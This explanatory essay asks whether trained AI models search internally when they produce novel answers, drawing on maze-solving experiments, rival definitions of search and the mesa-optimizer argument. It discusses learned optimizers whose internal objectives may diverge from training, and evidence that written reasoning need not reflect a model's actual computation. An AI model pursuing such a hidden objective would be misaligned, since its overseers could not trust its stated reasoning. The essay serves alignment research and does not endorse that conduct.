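# Whether a Learned Model Can Output a Novel Solution Without an Internal Search Process

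## How a learned model produces an answer

Suppose a researcher asks an AI model for a treatment for a disease that has none. The model names a compound, and trials later show that it works. People disagree about whether the model must have generated candidate compounds and discarded the bad ones. Some hold that any system that solves such a problem must do this, because only a few of the many possible compounds work. Others hold that training can give the model the answer or a way to compute it directly.

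The dispute matters in practice because a system that searches over plans may behave differently on new problems from one that applies learned rules. AI safety researchers have argued over which kind of system training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues coined the term "mesa-optimizer" for a trained model that itself searches for options that score well on an internal objective. They warned that this objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

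### Weights and training

Most current AI models are neural networks, and most large language models use a neural network design called the transformer. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and they determine what output the network produces for a given input. A small network that solves mazes can have 15 million weights, while the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family has about 27 billion.

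Training sets the weights, which start out random. A training program feeds the network an example and computes a loss, a number that is large when the network gave the correct output a low probability. (For language models the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability.) The program then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

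new *w* = old *w* − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is one weight, *L* is the loss, ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the loss as that weight changes, and *η* is a small step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. The program repeats it with new examples, hundreds of thousands of times for a maze network. A large language model trains on vastly more data, in the form of text. After training stops, the model ordinarily answers questions without changing its weights.

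Nobody writes the procedure that a trained network carries out. Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, so the weights may end up encoding anything from remembered examples to a working algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues stress that an observer cannot determine which from good results alone. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle very well without running any optimisation, because the person who designed it had already searched for a good design.

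### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the input through all of a network's layers. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, and each layer in turn updates these lists. A transformer layer first updates each token's list using information from earlier tokens (the "attention" step), then transforms each list separately. The numbers passed between layers are called activations. The last layer's output is converted into a probability for every possible next token, and a small program picks one.

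Engineers choose the number of layers before training begins. Each layer has its own trained weights, so a standard model cannot add layers when a problem is hard. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, because each layer reads only the results of the layer below.

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) gives upper bounds on the serial depth of the Gemma 3 models, meaning the longest run of operations in which each has to wait for the one before. To calculate them, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah broke the network down into elementary operations with at most two inputs each. At the maximum input length, the bound is 4,490 steps for the smallest model and 11,662 for the largest. Doubling the input length adds only 20 steps to the largest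 model's bound.

A single pass runs a few thousand steps in sequence, with an enormous amount of parallel work at each step, which leaves room for more than a reflexive response. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes studies in which one pass answered a question in two stages. For example, when asked who the mother of a song's singer is, a model may identify the singer in its early layers and use that result in later layers to retrieve the mother's name. But a single pass can't continue until the problem is solved, because it always ends after the same number of layers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main limitation because, in the kind of search it discusses, both the next step and when to stop depend on what has been found so far.

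### Tokens and written reasoning

A forward pass of a language model yields one token. To generate longer text, a program appends the chosen token to the input and runs the network again, repeating this until the text is complete.

Written reasoning, also called chain of thought, uses this loop. The model writes intermediate text before its answer, and each token of that text requires one more forward pass. A thousand tokens of reasoning therefore take a thousand passes in sequence, and each pass can read the tokens that earlier passes produced. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that in a standard transformer, a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through this text. The extra passes greatly increase the model's computational power. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth, given *T*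 steps of written reasoning, can solve any problem that a logic circuit of size *T* can solve.

Working models also depend on written reasoning. In an experiment by He and colleagues, open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights wrote out their reasoning on two sets of competition mathematics problems, and the researchers erased it before the models gave their answers. The share of correct answers fell by 52 to 82 percentage points.

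Some designs depart from this pattern. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) analyses models that perform extra steps without writing them out, for instance by running the same layers in a loop. *Library of Layers (LoL)* (2026) describes an experimental transformer that chooses the order of its layers while it runs. The distinction between one pass and many is less clear for such systems.

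### Four places where search can happen, in a maze

Search, loosely defined, means generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to choose what to do next. It can happen during training, inside a forward pass, in the model's written reasoning, or in an outer loop, where a program or laboratory collects many of the model's outputs and keeps the best. A maze is a small enough problem to illustrate all four.

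In "Beyond A*", Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to find the shortest routes through mazes on a square grid. Each maze was given as a row of tokens listing the start, the goal and the walls. The correct routes came from A*, a standard route-finding program that keeps a list of cells it could visit next. For each cell, A* adds the steps taken so far to an estimate of the steps still to go, then explores the cell with the lowest total. In one three-by-three maze from the paper, A* has two cells to choose from after its first step, each two steps from the start and an estimated one step from the goal. It explores one, finds the goal next to it, and never explores the other. In a large maze, most of the cells A* explores can lie off the final route.

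Search can first occur during training. Hubinger and colleagues describe learning algorithms in general as searches through possible weights for those that score well. For the maze network, gradient descent adjusted millions of weights using up to about a million example mazes, and A* had already searched each of these mazes to find the correct route. Both searches ended before the network received any test mazes, none of which appeared in the training set.

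Suppose the network has to output the route directly, with no written working. It emits the route cell by cell, and at a fork, the few forward passes that write the next cell's coordinates have to determine which way to go. The network's layers might trace both branches in the activations and compare where they lead, which would be internal search. They might instead apply a heuristic, a learned rule that links certain patterns of walls to certain moves. Another possibility is dead-end filling, which *Library of Layers (LoL)* lists among the ways of solving an eight-by-eight maze. This procedure repeatedly blocks every cell that has only one way out, apart from the start and the goal. In a maze without loops, this leaves only the route, without ever comparing one route with another. All these procedures could produce the same tokens. *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*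 (2024) found that small maze-solving networks use an internal model of the maze to produce the route, but either a search or a fixed rule could use such a model.

A model that reasons in writing carries out the search in its output. Lehnert and colleagues trained a second group of networks to write out the A* record before giving the route, including every cell added to the list, every cell explored and the two costs of each. These networks generate candidates in text, including dead ends, and later tokens can depend on how earlier candidates turned out.

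The outer loop runs outside the network. A program picks each token partly at random, so the same maze can yield different routes on different runs. Lehnert and colleagues drew 64 answers per maze and counted the maze as solved if any of them was a shortest route.

### Which of the four did the work

A follow-up from the same laboratory makes it possible to separate some of these contributions. In *Dualformer*, Su, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) trained one network that can either give the route directly or write out a search first, depending on a single token in its prompt. During training they randomly deleted parts of the A* record, and in about one case in twenty all of it. They compared this network with two others of the same size, one trained on routes alone and the other on complete search records. The results below are for 1,000 unseen mazes of 30 by 30 cells, with 64 answers drawn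 for each.

| Training data | How the network answers | Mazes with at least one shortest route among 64 answers | Mazes with at least three | Average length of written search (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes alone | Directly | 30.0% | 26.0% | none |
| Search records with random deletions | Directly | 80.0% | 66.0% | none |
| Search records with random deletions | Written search first | 97.6% | 93.2% | 854 |
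| Complete search records | Written search first | 93.3% | 82.4% | 1,538 |

The first two rows differ only in training. The networks have the same number of layers, neither writes any working, and both get 64 attempts, so the jump from 30% to 80% must come from the weights they learned. This is surprising because only one in twenty of the better network's training examples showed a route without a written search. Practice at writing searches seems to have improved the answers it gives without writing one. The percentages don't show whether the better network carries out a compressed search inside each pass or has learned better rules about mazes.

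When the same network writes out its search first, the figure rises from 80% to 97.6%. The outer loop of repeated sampling and checking also contributes, though the overall score doesn't show how much. In 14% of the mazes (the gap between 80.0% and 66.0%), only one or two of the 64 direct answers were shortest routes. A single attempt at one of those mazes would nearly always have failed, so the success there came largely from sampling many answers and checking them with a program.

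What happens in one of the four places can also affect another. In an experiment on Sokoban, a puzzle in which a worker pushes boxes onto marked squares, Lehnert and colleagues drew 32 answers for each training puzzle, kept the shortest one that ended in an optimal solution, and trained the network further on those. An outer loop selected the examples, and gradient descent then adjusted the weights to fit them. After three rounds, the network's written searches were on average 26.8% shorter than those of A*.

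The search a model writes out may not be how it finds its answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained networks to solve mazes using shuffled records of A* searches, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. On new mazes of the kind used in training, these networks found a valid route 83.3% of the time, compared with 79.9% for networks trained on the correct records and 10.0% for networks trained on routes alone. The searches written by the networks trained on shuffled records were never valid for the maze they were solving. Something about producing the extra text helped a great deal, but it was not the search the text appeared to describe. This is compatible with what He and colleagues found when they erased written reasoning, because their account requires only that the text carry information the model can use, whether or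 not people can read it.

The same uncertainty applies to the imagined treatment. If a laboratory tested the model's hundred best suggestions until one worked, much of the searching happened in the laboratory. If the model wrote fifty pages comparing compounds, the search may be in those pages, though the shuffled mazes are a reason for caution. "The model found it" could describe either case, or a third in which the model output the name on its first attempt with no working.

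The third case raises the question most clearly. Nothing outside the network selected the answer, and the model wrote no text before it. Any comparison of compounds for this disease must therefore have happened in the activations, within the fixed number of layers of a forward pass or over the few passes needed to spell the name. Otherwise, the model produced the answer from its weights without comparing candidates.

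## What counts as search and what counts as a novel solution

Whether a model compared compounds in its activations depends partly on what counts as comparing. People use "search" for very different processes. A 2024 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare lists two search methods: chain of thought, where a model writes out its reasoning, and best-of-N, where it generates many answers and the best is kept. But a chain of thought can go from question to answer without considering an alternative. Two researchers could therefore agree on every step of a network's computation and still disagree about whether it searched.

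### Four definitions

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on "some objective function that is explicitly represented within the system". A planning program qualifies because it looks through possible plans, and gradient descent qualifies too. An image classifier generally does not, although gradient descent optimized it. The definition does not explain "searching", and *Searching for Search* (2022), an essay on how to find search inside transformers, starts from that omission.

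As recently as 2026, *Deep Learning for Physicists* contrasted a model that searches for a good answer by planning with one that memorises a good output for each situation. This contrast leaves out models that do neither, such as a maze network that learned dead-end filling.

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, instead defines search as "a process that evaluates a number of candidates before returning the best one", and the more candidates a process evaluates, the more search-like it is. The scale runs from a program that enumerates possible actions and works out the consequences of each to one that maps its input straight to an action. Vendrov also considers how much of the result comes from the evaluation. A network that ran five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers before acting would not be very search-like, because most of the result would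 come from whatever produced the starting point and the error signal. Vendrov uses this definition to argue that gradient descent seldom favours models that search.

The alignment researcher John Wentworth disagreed in the comments on Vendrov's post. He counts as search any process that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. In his view, enumerating actions and evaluating their consequences is only the crudest method. He argued that people working on hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies, and little on particular solutions. *Searching for Search (old)*, a set of draft notes, gives the example of someone planning a trip to London who knows they will have to fly. They first plan how to get to an airport, which rules out countless other plans without anyone listing them. *Searching for Search* points out that a chess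 player may search over threats rather than moves, because any successful plan has to deal with the threats.

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) splits optimisation into two clusters. A selection process can construct any option in its space, gets feedback on how good that option is, and tries again. Only the final choice matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, so every decision matters. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers towards its target and cannot go back. *Control vs Selection* (2024) describes finding the same target by selection, using a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back.

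A single system can do both selection and control. A chess program cannot take back its moves in a real game, but it chooses each one by examining many possible moves. Demski treats the distinction as rough and notes that selection describes what happens inside a process, while an observer can judge control by its results.

### Seven hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to seven cases. The people named at the top gave some of the verdicts themselves, and the others follow from the wording of their definitions.

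| Case | Hubinger and colleagues: an optimizer? | Vendrov: search? | Wentworth: search? | Demski: selection or control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | No | No | No, if it covers few problems | Control, if either |
| Thermostat | No | No | No | Control |
| Gauss-Jordan elimination | No | No | Yes, as Vendrov reads the definition | Control, if either |
| A* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
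| Gradient descent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Selection |
| Network that settles on an answer | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if it accepts a broad class of problems | Unclear |
| Person weighing two options | Only if the objective is explicit | Barely | Yes, as part of general problem-solving | Selection within control |

Gauss-Jordan elimination is a method for solving several linear equations at once. Given *x* + *y* = 10 and *x* − *y* = 4, it subtracts one equation from the other to get 2*y* = 6, so *y* = 3 and *x* = 7. It never tries values for *x* and *y* and then rejects them. Vendrov finds it strange to call this method search, and argues that Wentworth's definition would include it because it takes in a problem and returns a solution.

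Another commenter in the same discussion objected that Wentworth's definition would also include lookup tables, which store an answer for each question. The reply was that search excludes methods that work for only a small number of problems. This rules out ordinary tables, but a table large enough to cover a broad class of problems would still fit, because the definition places no condition on how the process works internally.

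An ordinary thermostat compares the room's temperature with the target and applies a fixed rule. *Searching for Searching for Search* (2024) notes that one could describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down". However, the thermostat doesn't evaluate both options.

Gradient descent fits all four definitions, yet people who agree on what it does still disagree about whether it counts as search. It holds one setting of the weights at a time and modifies it. When *Optimisation* (2026) described gradient descent as a selective process, a commenter objected that it has no pool of candidates and no step that accepts some and rejects others. Another replied that it effectively chooses among all the small steps available at each point. Vendrov counts the settings it passes through, often millions of them, as candidates. Wentworth also calls it search, but thinks that evaluating candidates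 contributes almost nothing, since the slope gives the direction of the next step.

A network that settles on an answer raises the same difficulty. Suppose each unit in a network stands for one possible entry in a sudoku grid, such as a 5 in the top left corner. Compatible entries strengthen each other, incompatible ones suppress each other, and the units keep updating until nothing changes. Rival entries compete, and the overall state tends to fit the rules better as it changes, although the network never compares complete grids. If the successive weights in gradient descent are candidates, the successive states of this network seem to be candidates too. It is also unclear whether the network has an explicit objective, because the rules of sudoku are present only in the strengths of its connections.

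The requirement of an explicit objective is also hard to apply to people. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of optimizers that evolution produced, but Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, argues that humans don't meet their definition. In Barnett's view, the brain usually considers three or four alternatives at most and relies mostly on heuristics, and there is little reason to think that it compares the alternatives against an explicit objective. Someone who listed possible actions and their costs in a spreadsheet and chose the cheapest would meet the definition. A commenter asked why an objective encoded in the brain's connections should not count as explicit. Barnett answered that information is explicit only if someone could easily extract it. On that reading, whether a system is an optimizer depends partly on the quality of the tools people have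 for examining it.

Barnett also describes a simple network that collects keys in a game. It heads for a key if it sees one and otherwise follows the wall. The network makes its only comparison at the end, when it picks the action with the highest output number, though an observer might think it compares plans. Language models similarly end with a probability for every possible next token. If choosing among those probabilities counted as search, every language model would search whenever it produced a token, leaving no output without search to investigate. It is more useful to ask how a network computes its output numbers. The key-collecting network might work out where each action leads, or it might have learned to move left when it sees a key on the left.

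### Which disagreements are only verbal

Much of the dispute between Vendrov and Wentworth is over whether the word "search" should cover all general problem-solving. Both accept that A* examines many candidates and that people solving hard problems examine few. Vendrov eventually adopted Demski's term "selection" to avoid the confusion.

The meaning of the claim about the imagined treatment depends on the definition of search. In Wentworth's sense, a general system for finding treatments searches almost by definition. In Vendrov's sense, the claim is that the system evaluates many candidates, which could be false. Evidence that a model solves a broad range of problems would support the claim in Wentworth's sense but not settle it in Vendrov's.

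Other disagreements are factual and would remain even if everyone defined the terms the same way. They include whether the network represents an alternative that it does not output, whether anything in the network scores that alternative, and whether changing the score would change the answer.

*Searching for Searching for Search* reaches a similar position. Its author tried to define search in a way that covered everything people reasonably call search, including binary search, which can identify a number between 1 and 1,024 in ten steps by discarding half the remaining range each time. The author called the resulting definition too broad to be useful for examining networks, and suggests looking for component steps instead, such as generating, evaluating or eliminating options.

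A model could answer nearly every question by learned rules and still search on the few that matter most. A commenter on Barnett's post described a similar case, in which a prisoner spends an hour a day working on an escape and the other 23 hours living like the other inmates. This prisoner is about as likely to escape as one who thinks about nothing else.

### Long calculations and look-ahead

A process can take many steps without searching. Suppose someone puts a ball under one of five cups and is given a list of a thousand instructions, each of which rearranges (or permutes) the cups. They can work out where the ball ends up by applying the instructions in order, without considering alternatives or comparing scores.

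A shortcut is to combine neighbouring instructions in pairs, since each pair is equivalent to a single rearrangement. This turns 1,000 instructions into 500, then 250, and leaves one after ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the length of the list, which is why complexity theorists use such chains to study the limits of networks with a fixed number of layers.

A search does not have to take many steps in sequence. Finding which of a thousand listed compounds has a certain molecular weight takes up to a thousand comparisons, but none depends on another, so a thousand simple processors could make them all at once. Transformers are well suited to this kind of search because an attention step can compare one token with all the earlier ones in parallel.

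*Searching for Search (old)* gives two extreme cases. One is inverting a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input so that testing one input reveals nothing about the others. The only method is to guess, and any number of computers could share the guesses. The other is climbing a hill with a single peak. This can take many steps in sequence, but the climber can go uphill each time and gains little from exploring a second path. A maze lies in between, because its structure helps but often doesn't reveal early whether a path leads to the exit.

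A* has to compare candidates and work in sequence, since the cell it explores next depends on the costs of the cells it has already found. This makes it harder to fit into one forward pass than scanning a list. *Searching for Search* adds that each transformer layer has its own weights, so a network that evaluated candidates in several successive layers would have to learn the evaluation separately for each one. A wide, shallow search would avoid much of this repetition. Better results with written reasoning don't necessarily show that a model is searching, since it may have needed more steps in sequence and never compared any candidates.

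Look-ahead can also occur without search. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) defines planning inside a language model by two conditions. The model must have an internal representation of a later word or concept that causes it to produce that word, and the same representation must shape the text leading up to it. A model that completes "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an" because it is going to write "accountant" meets both conditions. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", an early representation of Austin may cause the model to write "Austin" later. But it probably doesn't cause the model to write "is", which is easy to predict without knowing the capital, so this would not count as planning.

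Neither condition requires a second candidate, and neither does the definition of planning in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025). That definition requires an early representation of a later word. Suppressing the representation must change the next word, change at least one word in between, and remove the later word from the output. The paper also recounts an earlier experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, in which representations of two possible rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active before the model began the line. When the experimenters suppressed "rabbit", the line ended in "habit". Having two candidates active at once is closer to search, but establishing search would also require showing that the model evaluated them and that the evaluation determined which one it used.

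### Degrees of novelty

A solution can be new to the model without being new to people. The routes through the unseen mazes were absent from the network's training data, but A* could find them all. The first treatment for a disease would be new to people as well.

Answers also differ in how far they are from what the model has seen. The lowest level is recall. A model that names vitamin C as the treatment for scurvy is repeating a fact found in many textbooks. The next level is a variation on a known answer. The cholesterol drug simvastatin differs from the older lovastatin by one small chemical group, so a model that had seen only lovastatin could produce simvastatin by changing that group.

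A model can go further by combining two known facts. Some medical papers had reported that fish oil made blood less viscous, while others had reported unusually viscous blood in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts blood flow to the fingers. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson used these findings to propose fish oil as a treatment. The step was short, but it required combining facts from separate groups of papers.

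The highest level is an answer that needs a long new derivation. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, completed with Richard Taylor's help, is more than a hundred pages long, and its later parts depend on results proved in earlier ones. No single change to a known proof would have produced it.

The length of an answer does not reveal its level. The name of a compound takes only a few tokens, whether the model recalled it, varied a known drug, worked through a long chain of biology or made a lucky guess. Outsiders also rarely have access to all of a model's training data, so they usually cannot rule out that an apparent derivation was recalled from an obscure page.

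Novelty and search need separate evidence, although they can occur together. Hubinger and colleagues give an example in which they do, contrasting plants, which apply heuristics that evolution selected, with humans, whose internal optimisation lets them do things that are entirely new from evolution's point of view, such as building computers. However, Gauss-Jordan elimination can solve equations that nobody has ever written down, and it compares no candidates. A model that learned such a procedure could produce correct new answers indefinitely. Finding an old answer may also involve search, as when a program scans a thousand records for a match.

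### Working definitions

From here on, search means generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide what to return or try next, as in the maze examples. This definition is close to Vendrov's and to what Demski calls selection, and it doesn't require an explicit objective. A candidate may be part of an answer, like a cell in A*, or a group of answers, like half the range in binary search. The items on a list that a program scans for a match also count as candidates. A person weighing two options is searching, though only slightly, and a settling network is a borderline case. Choosing a token from a model's final probabilities does not by itself count as search.

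A search may use heuristics to decide what to try, but a heuristic applied on its own is not search. The remaining terms are as follows:

- Look-ahead means computing a later state, word or move and using it to choose the present one. It becomes search only if the model evaluates alternatives.
- Amortisation means doing expensive problem-solving during training so that the trained model can answer new cases cheaply.
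- A novel solution is a correct answer that was not in the training data. It may or may not have been known to people.

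## The argument that a cure has to be searched for

Many people find it obvious that a model could not name a new treatment without searching for it. Their reasoning rests on four premises:

1. Treatments that work are very rare among the possible ones.
2. A model cannot read a new treatment off from what it has stored, because nobody has found it before.
3. Only a process that generates and evaluates candidates can hit so small a target reliably.
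4. Each result affects what is worth testing next, so the evaluations have to happen one after another.

If all of this is true, any system that reliably finds cures runs a long search. The premises leave open where the search happens, so the argument applies to a model's activations only when the model answers at once and without outside help. The argument also covers only reliable systems, since a single success could be a lucky guess.

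### How rare the answers are

The number of possible treatments is enormous. A protein drug might be a chain of 100 amino acids, and with 20 kinds to choose from at each position, there are about 10^130 possible chains. For comparison, Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, puts the number of legal positions in the board game Go at 10^170 and the number of atoms in the known universe at 10^80. No system could check every chain or every Go position one at a time.

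*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* (Raemon, 2022), a fictionalised version of a real conversation with John Wentworth, applies this point to plans for curing cancer. Wentworth's character argues that the space of plans is exponentially large and that most plans in it fail. He suggests that many people would mistakenly expect about half of any hundred plans written by an "oracle", an AI that only answers questions, to be reasonable. In his view, the hard part is finding a good plan, so the difficulty is the same whether the AI carries out the plan or only writes it down.

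The rarer good answers are, the more information it takes to pick one out. If one compound in a thousand works, someone has to halve the options about ten times to isolate it, and if one in a billion works, about thirty times. But rarity does not determine how many compounds anyone has to examine. Gauss-Jordan elimination, for instance, can find the one pair of numbers that solves two linear equations, out of infinitely many pairs, without trying any.

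Ordinary sentences are also rare among possible strings of words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 different strings of 20 words, and nearly all of them are gibberish. Language models routinely write grammatical sentences without a separate program to filter out the gibberish. The network may still compare a few words or phrases internally, but it clearly doesn't check every possible string.

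Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in the first comment on Raemon's post. He proposed replacing "cure cancer" throughout with other tasks, including these:

- winning a chess game against a grandmaster
- writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's
- solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers that was unsolved when he wrote
- founding a billion-dollar company
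- taking over the galaxy

The argument has the same structure for each task. Ngo thought it clearly failed for chess, very likely failed for the poem and probably failed for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to grant it for the galaxy. Every task on the list has a huge space of options, so he asked what else determines whether the argument holds for curing cancer.

Ngo was arguing against the claim that training an AI to do such things would produce a dangerous agent with goals of its own. His list is weaker evidence against the claim that the AI would have to search. One commenter replied that most programs anyone could imagine writing for these tasks would search through actions and evaluate their consequences, and that chess programs, the only programs for these tasks that existed at the time, did that. The list still shows that the number of options alone doesn't establish that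 a task requires search, so someone who thinks cures require it needs a further fact about cures.

### New answers and stored knowledge

A model cannot recall a novel solution, but the solution may follow in a step or two from facts and procedures the model has stored, as the fish oil proposal followed from two groups of medical papers. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that nothing the model has stored leads directly to the answer.

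The psychologist Donald Campbell defended a very general version of that claim in *Blind Variation and Selective Retention in Creative Thought as in Other Knowledge Processes* (1960). He held that every real gain in knowledge needs a source of variations, a consistent way of selecting among them, and a way of preserving the ones that succeed. The variations are "blind", though not necessarily random, in that whoever produces them doesn't know beforehand which will work. On this view, a chemist who could pick the right compound before any trial would already have the knowledge that the trial was meant to provide.

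Campbell knew that people often solve problems with little trial and error, but he explained their shortcuts as products of earlier trial and error. Eyesight, for example, spares an animal from finding obstacles by bumping into them, but it had to evolve first. This explanation helps the case that a model can produce a novel solution without searching, because training is also a long process of adjustment and selection that could give a model its own shortcuts. Campbell also claimed that using a shortcut still involves some blind variation. The search argument depends on this claim, which is harder to accept. People had to discover Gauss-Jordan elimination, for example, but they can now apply it to new equations without guessing.

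Psychologists who study animals have had to distinguish between the same two possibilities. They define insight as "the sudden emergence of a complete solution without trial and error", and Halina describes how they test for it. In one task, food hangs from a bird's perch on a long string. In a 1995 study, a raven pecked at the string a few times, then suddenly pulled up a length of it, stepped on the slack and reached down for more. It repeated this without error until it had the food. Researchers who credit the raven with insight suppose that it simulated the actions mentally before it began. Other researchers interpret the results differently, but if the first group is right, the raven did its trial and error internally.

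A crow called Betty became famous for a similar feat. Researchers at Oxford gave her a straight wire and a hooked one to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. When another crow flew off with the hooked wire, Betty bent the straight one into a hook and got the food. This looked like insight until later work found that New Caledonian crows, her species, naturally make hooked tools. Betty also sometimes modified a tool and then used the wrong end. She may have been following an evolved routine, although researchers don't yet know how flexible it is.

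Both birds succeeded without practising the task, so an observer could not tell from the success alone whether a bird had compared options or used something it had already learned or inherited. Psychologists try to rule out the second explanation by choosing problems that neither the animal nor its ancestors are likely to have met. This is much harder with a language model, whose training text covers a large share of the problems people know.

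### Whether only generating and testing works

The argument depends most on the premise that a good answer can be found only by generating and testing candidates. This is a claim about every possible method, so it rules out producing the answer directly. Most people on both sides accept that good answers are rare, and a novel answer is by definition missing from the training data, but neither fact rules out a direct method.

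The best-known source of this argument is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), a lecture by the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. In their "heuristic search hypothesis", they proposed that systems that store and manipulate symbols, among which they counted people, solve problems by generating symbol structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. They generalised from two decades of computer programs and studies of human problem-solving, and did not try to prove that no other method could exist.

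Newell and Simon also discussed equations such as *ax* + *b* = *cx* + *d*. A crude program could generate numbers and test each one in the equation. A better program rearranges the equation, choosing each step to bring it closer to the form "*x* = a number". Newell and Simon treated both as ways of generating structures, and said that the amount of search does not measure intelligence. They considered a problem hard if solving it *without* the relevant knowledge would take a great deal of search.

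Their hypothesis is therefore close to Wentworth's broad sense of search. A model that derived a cure through a chain of deductions, without considering any other compound, would fit the hypothesis. If search has to involve comparing candidates, then the program that rearranges equations, which comes from their own lecture, is an exception to the hypothesis.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, put forward a similar view in a written conversation with Ngo in September 2021, which they later published. He described certain hard problems as searches for an input that scores well. One function turns the input into a result, and a second function scores that result. For a disease, the input is a compound, the result is what happens in the patient's body, and the score reflects how well the patient recovers. Yudkowsky said his own model of intelligence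 would be wrong if such problems turned out not to be search problems.

His description fits the problem, but the method of solving it may be quite different. Linear equations have the same form. The input is a pair of numbers, the result is what the equations give for that pair, and the score is highest when both sides match, but people solve them by working backwards from the result they want. The case for search is stronger with diseases because nobody knows how to work backwards from a recovered patient to a compound. But this is a limit of current medical knowledge, and it does not rule out that a network trained on enough biology could learn to do part of it.

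Ngo asked whether an AI could become extremely good at proving theorems without acquiring goals about the outside world. He cited GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky attributed its abilities to a huge number of memorised "shallow patterns" and expected harder tasks to need deeper ones. He conceded that a system that had memorised a great many shallow proof patterns might be able to prove the ABC conjecture, a difficult claim about whole numbers, without ever understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. But he expected such a system to rely on very deep search as well as a very large memory.

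In November 2021 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah summarised the argument in a published exchange with Yudkowsky. According to Shah's summary, the *simplest* way to get a plan with a large effect on the world is to forecast what will happen, think of obstacles and search for routes around them, and long lists of shallow heuristics are unlikely to be enough. This is easier to defend than the stronger claim that nothing else could work. Yudkowsky corrected several other parts of the summary.

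Shah strongly agreed that high-impact plans require this kind of reasoning, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about how AI systems would come to do it. He expected their heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced such plans, and he thought Yudkowsky expected a sharper change from using many heuristics to planning. If Shah is right, there may be no clear point at which a network stops applying heuristics and starts to search.

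### Whether the tests have to happen in order

Suppose a chemist can alter a compound at 20 positions, with three options for each, giving about 3.5 billion possible versions. If a test shows only whether a finished version works, the chemist may have to make nearly all of them. If each test also shows whether the latest change was an improvement, the chemist can settle one position at a time and needs at most 60 tests.

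The chemistry determines whether these 60 tests have to happen in order. If each position's effect is independent of the others, the chemist can run all 60 tests on the same day and combine the best option at each position. If the best option at one position depends on the choices already made, the tests take 20 rounds, one after another.

Drug researchers can screen thousands of compounds in parallel. They can also modify a promising compound repeatedly, basing each change on earlier test results. The premise about order is therefore true of only some searches for a cure.

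The order matters because a search of many dependent rounds may not fit into one forward pass. Someone who rejects the premise can still believe that the model searched, and loses only the reason to think the search must have been long and sequential.

### A toy model of when training favours search

Hubinger and colleagues argue that training on sufficiently varied tasks will tend to produce models that search, because search works better than fixed rules on such tasks. They do not claim that only search could work. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, Hubinger also gave generalisation to new situations as a reason to expect learned search.

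Their argument uses a quantity called optimisation power, which they measure in bits. Each bit halves the remaining options. Some of the halving can happen during training, which tunes the model's rules, and some can happen when the model runs. Training has to divide its effort among all the tasks the model will face, whereas a model that searches can put its whole effort into the task in front of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* expresses this as a formula:

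optimisation per task = (*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

*P* is the total optimisation power that training applies, which should be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. *N* is the number of distinct tasks, each of which needs a completely different way of acting. *x* is the number of bits of search the model performs on each task, and *f*(*x*) is the optimisation power needed to produce a model that can search that much. The remaining power, *P* − *f*(*x*), goes into rules for particular tasks. The formal model assumes that training settles on the value of *x* that maximises the total.

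The paper gives no numbers, but a simple example can illustrate the formula. In the one below, *P* is 1,000 bits and each bit of search requires 10 bits of training, so *f*(*x*) = 10*x*. Training can therefore produce at most 100 bits of search. The table gives the optimisation per task, in bits.

| Number of distinct tasks (*N*) | No search (*x* = 0) | Some search (*x* = 50) | Full search (*x* = 100) |
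|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 150 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 50.5 | 100 |

With five tasks, using all of the training for rules works best and gives each task 200 bits. With 20 tasks, doing the same gives each task only 50 bits, while full search gives 100. The break-even point is ten tasks, because each additional bit of search uses up 10 bits of training, which would otherwise have added one bit to each task.

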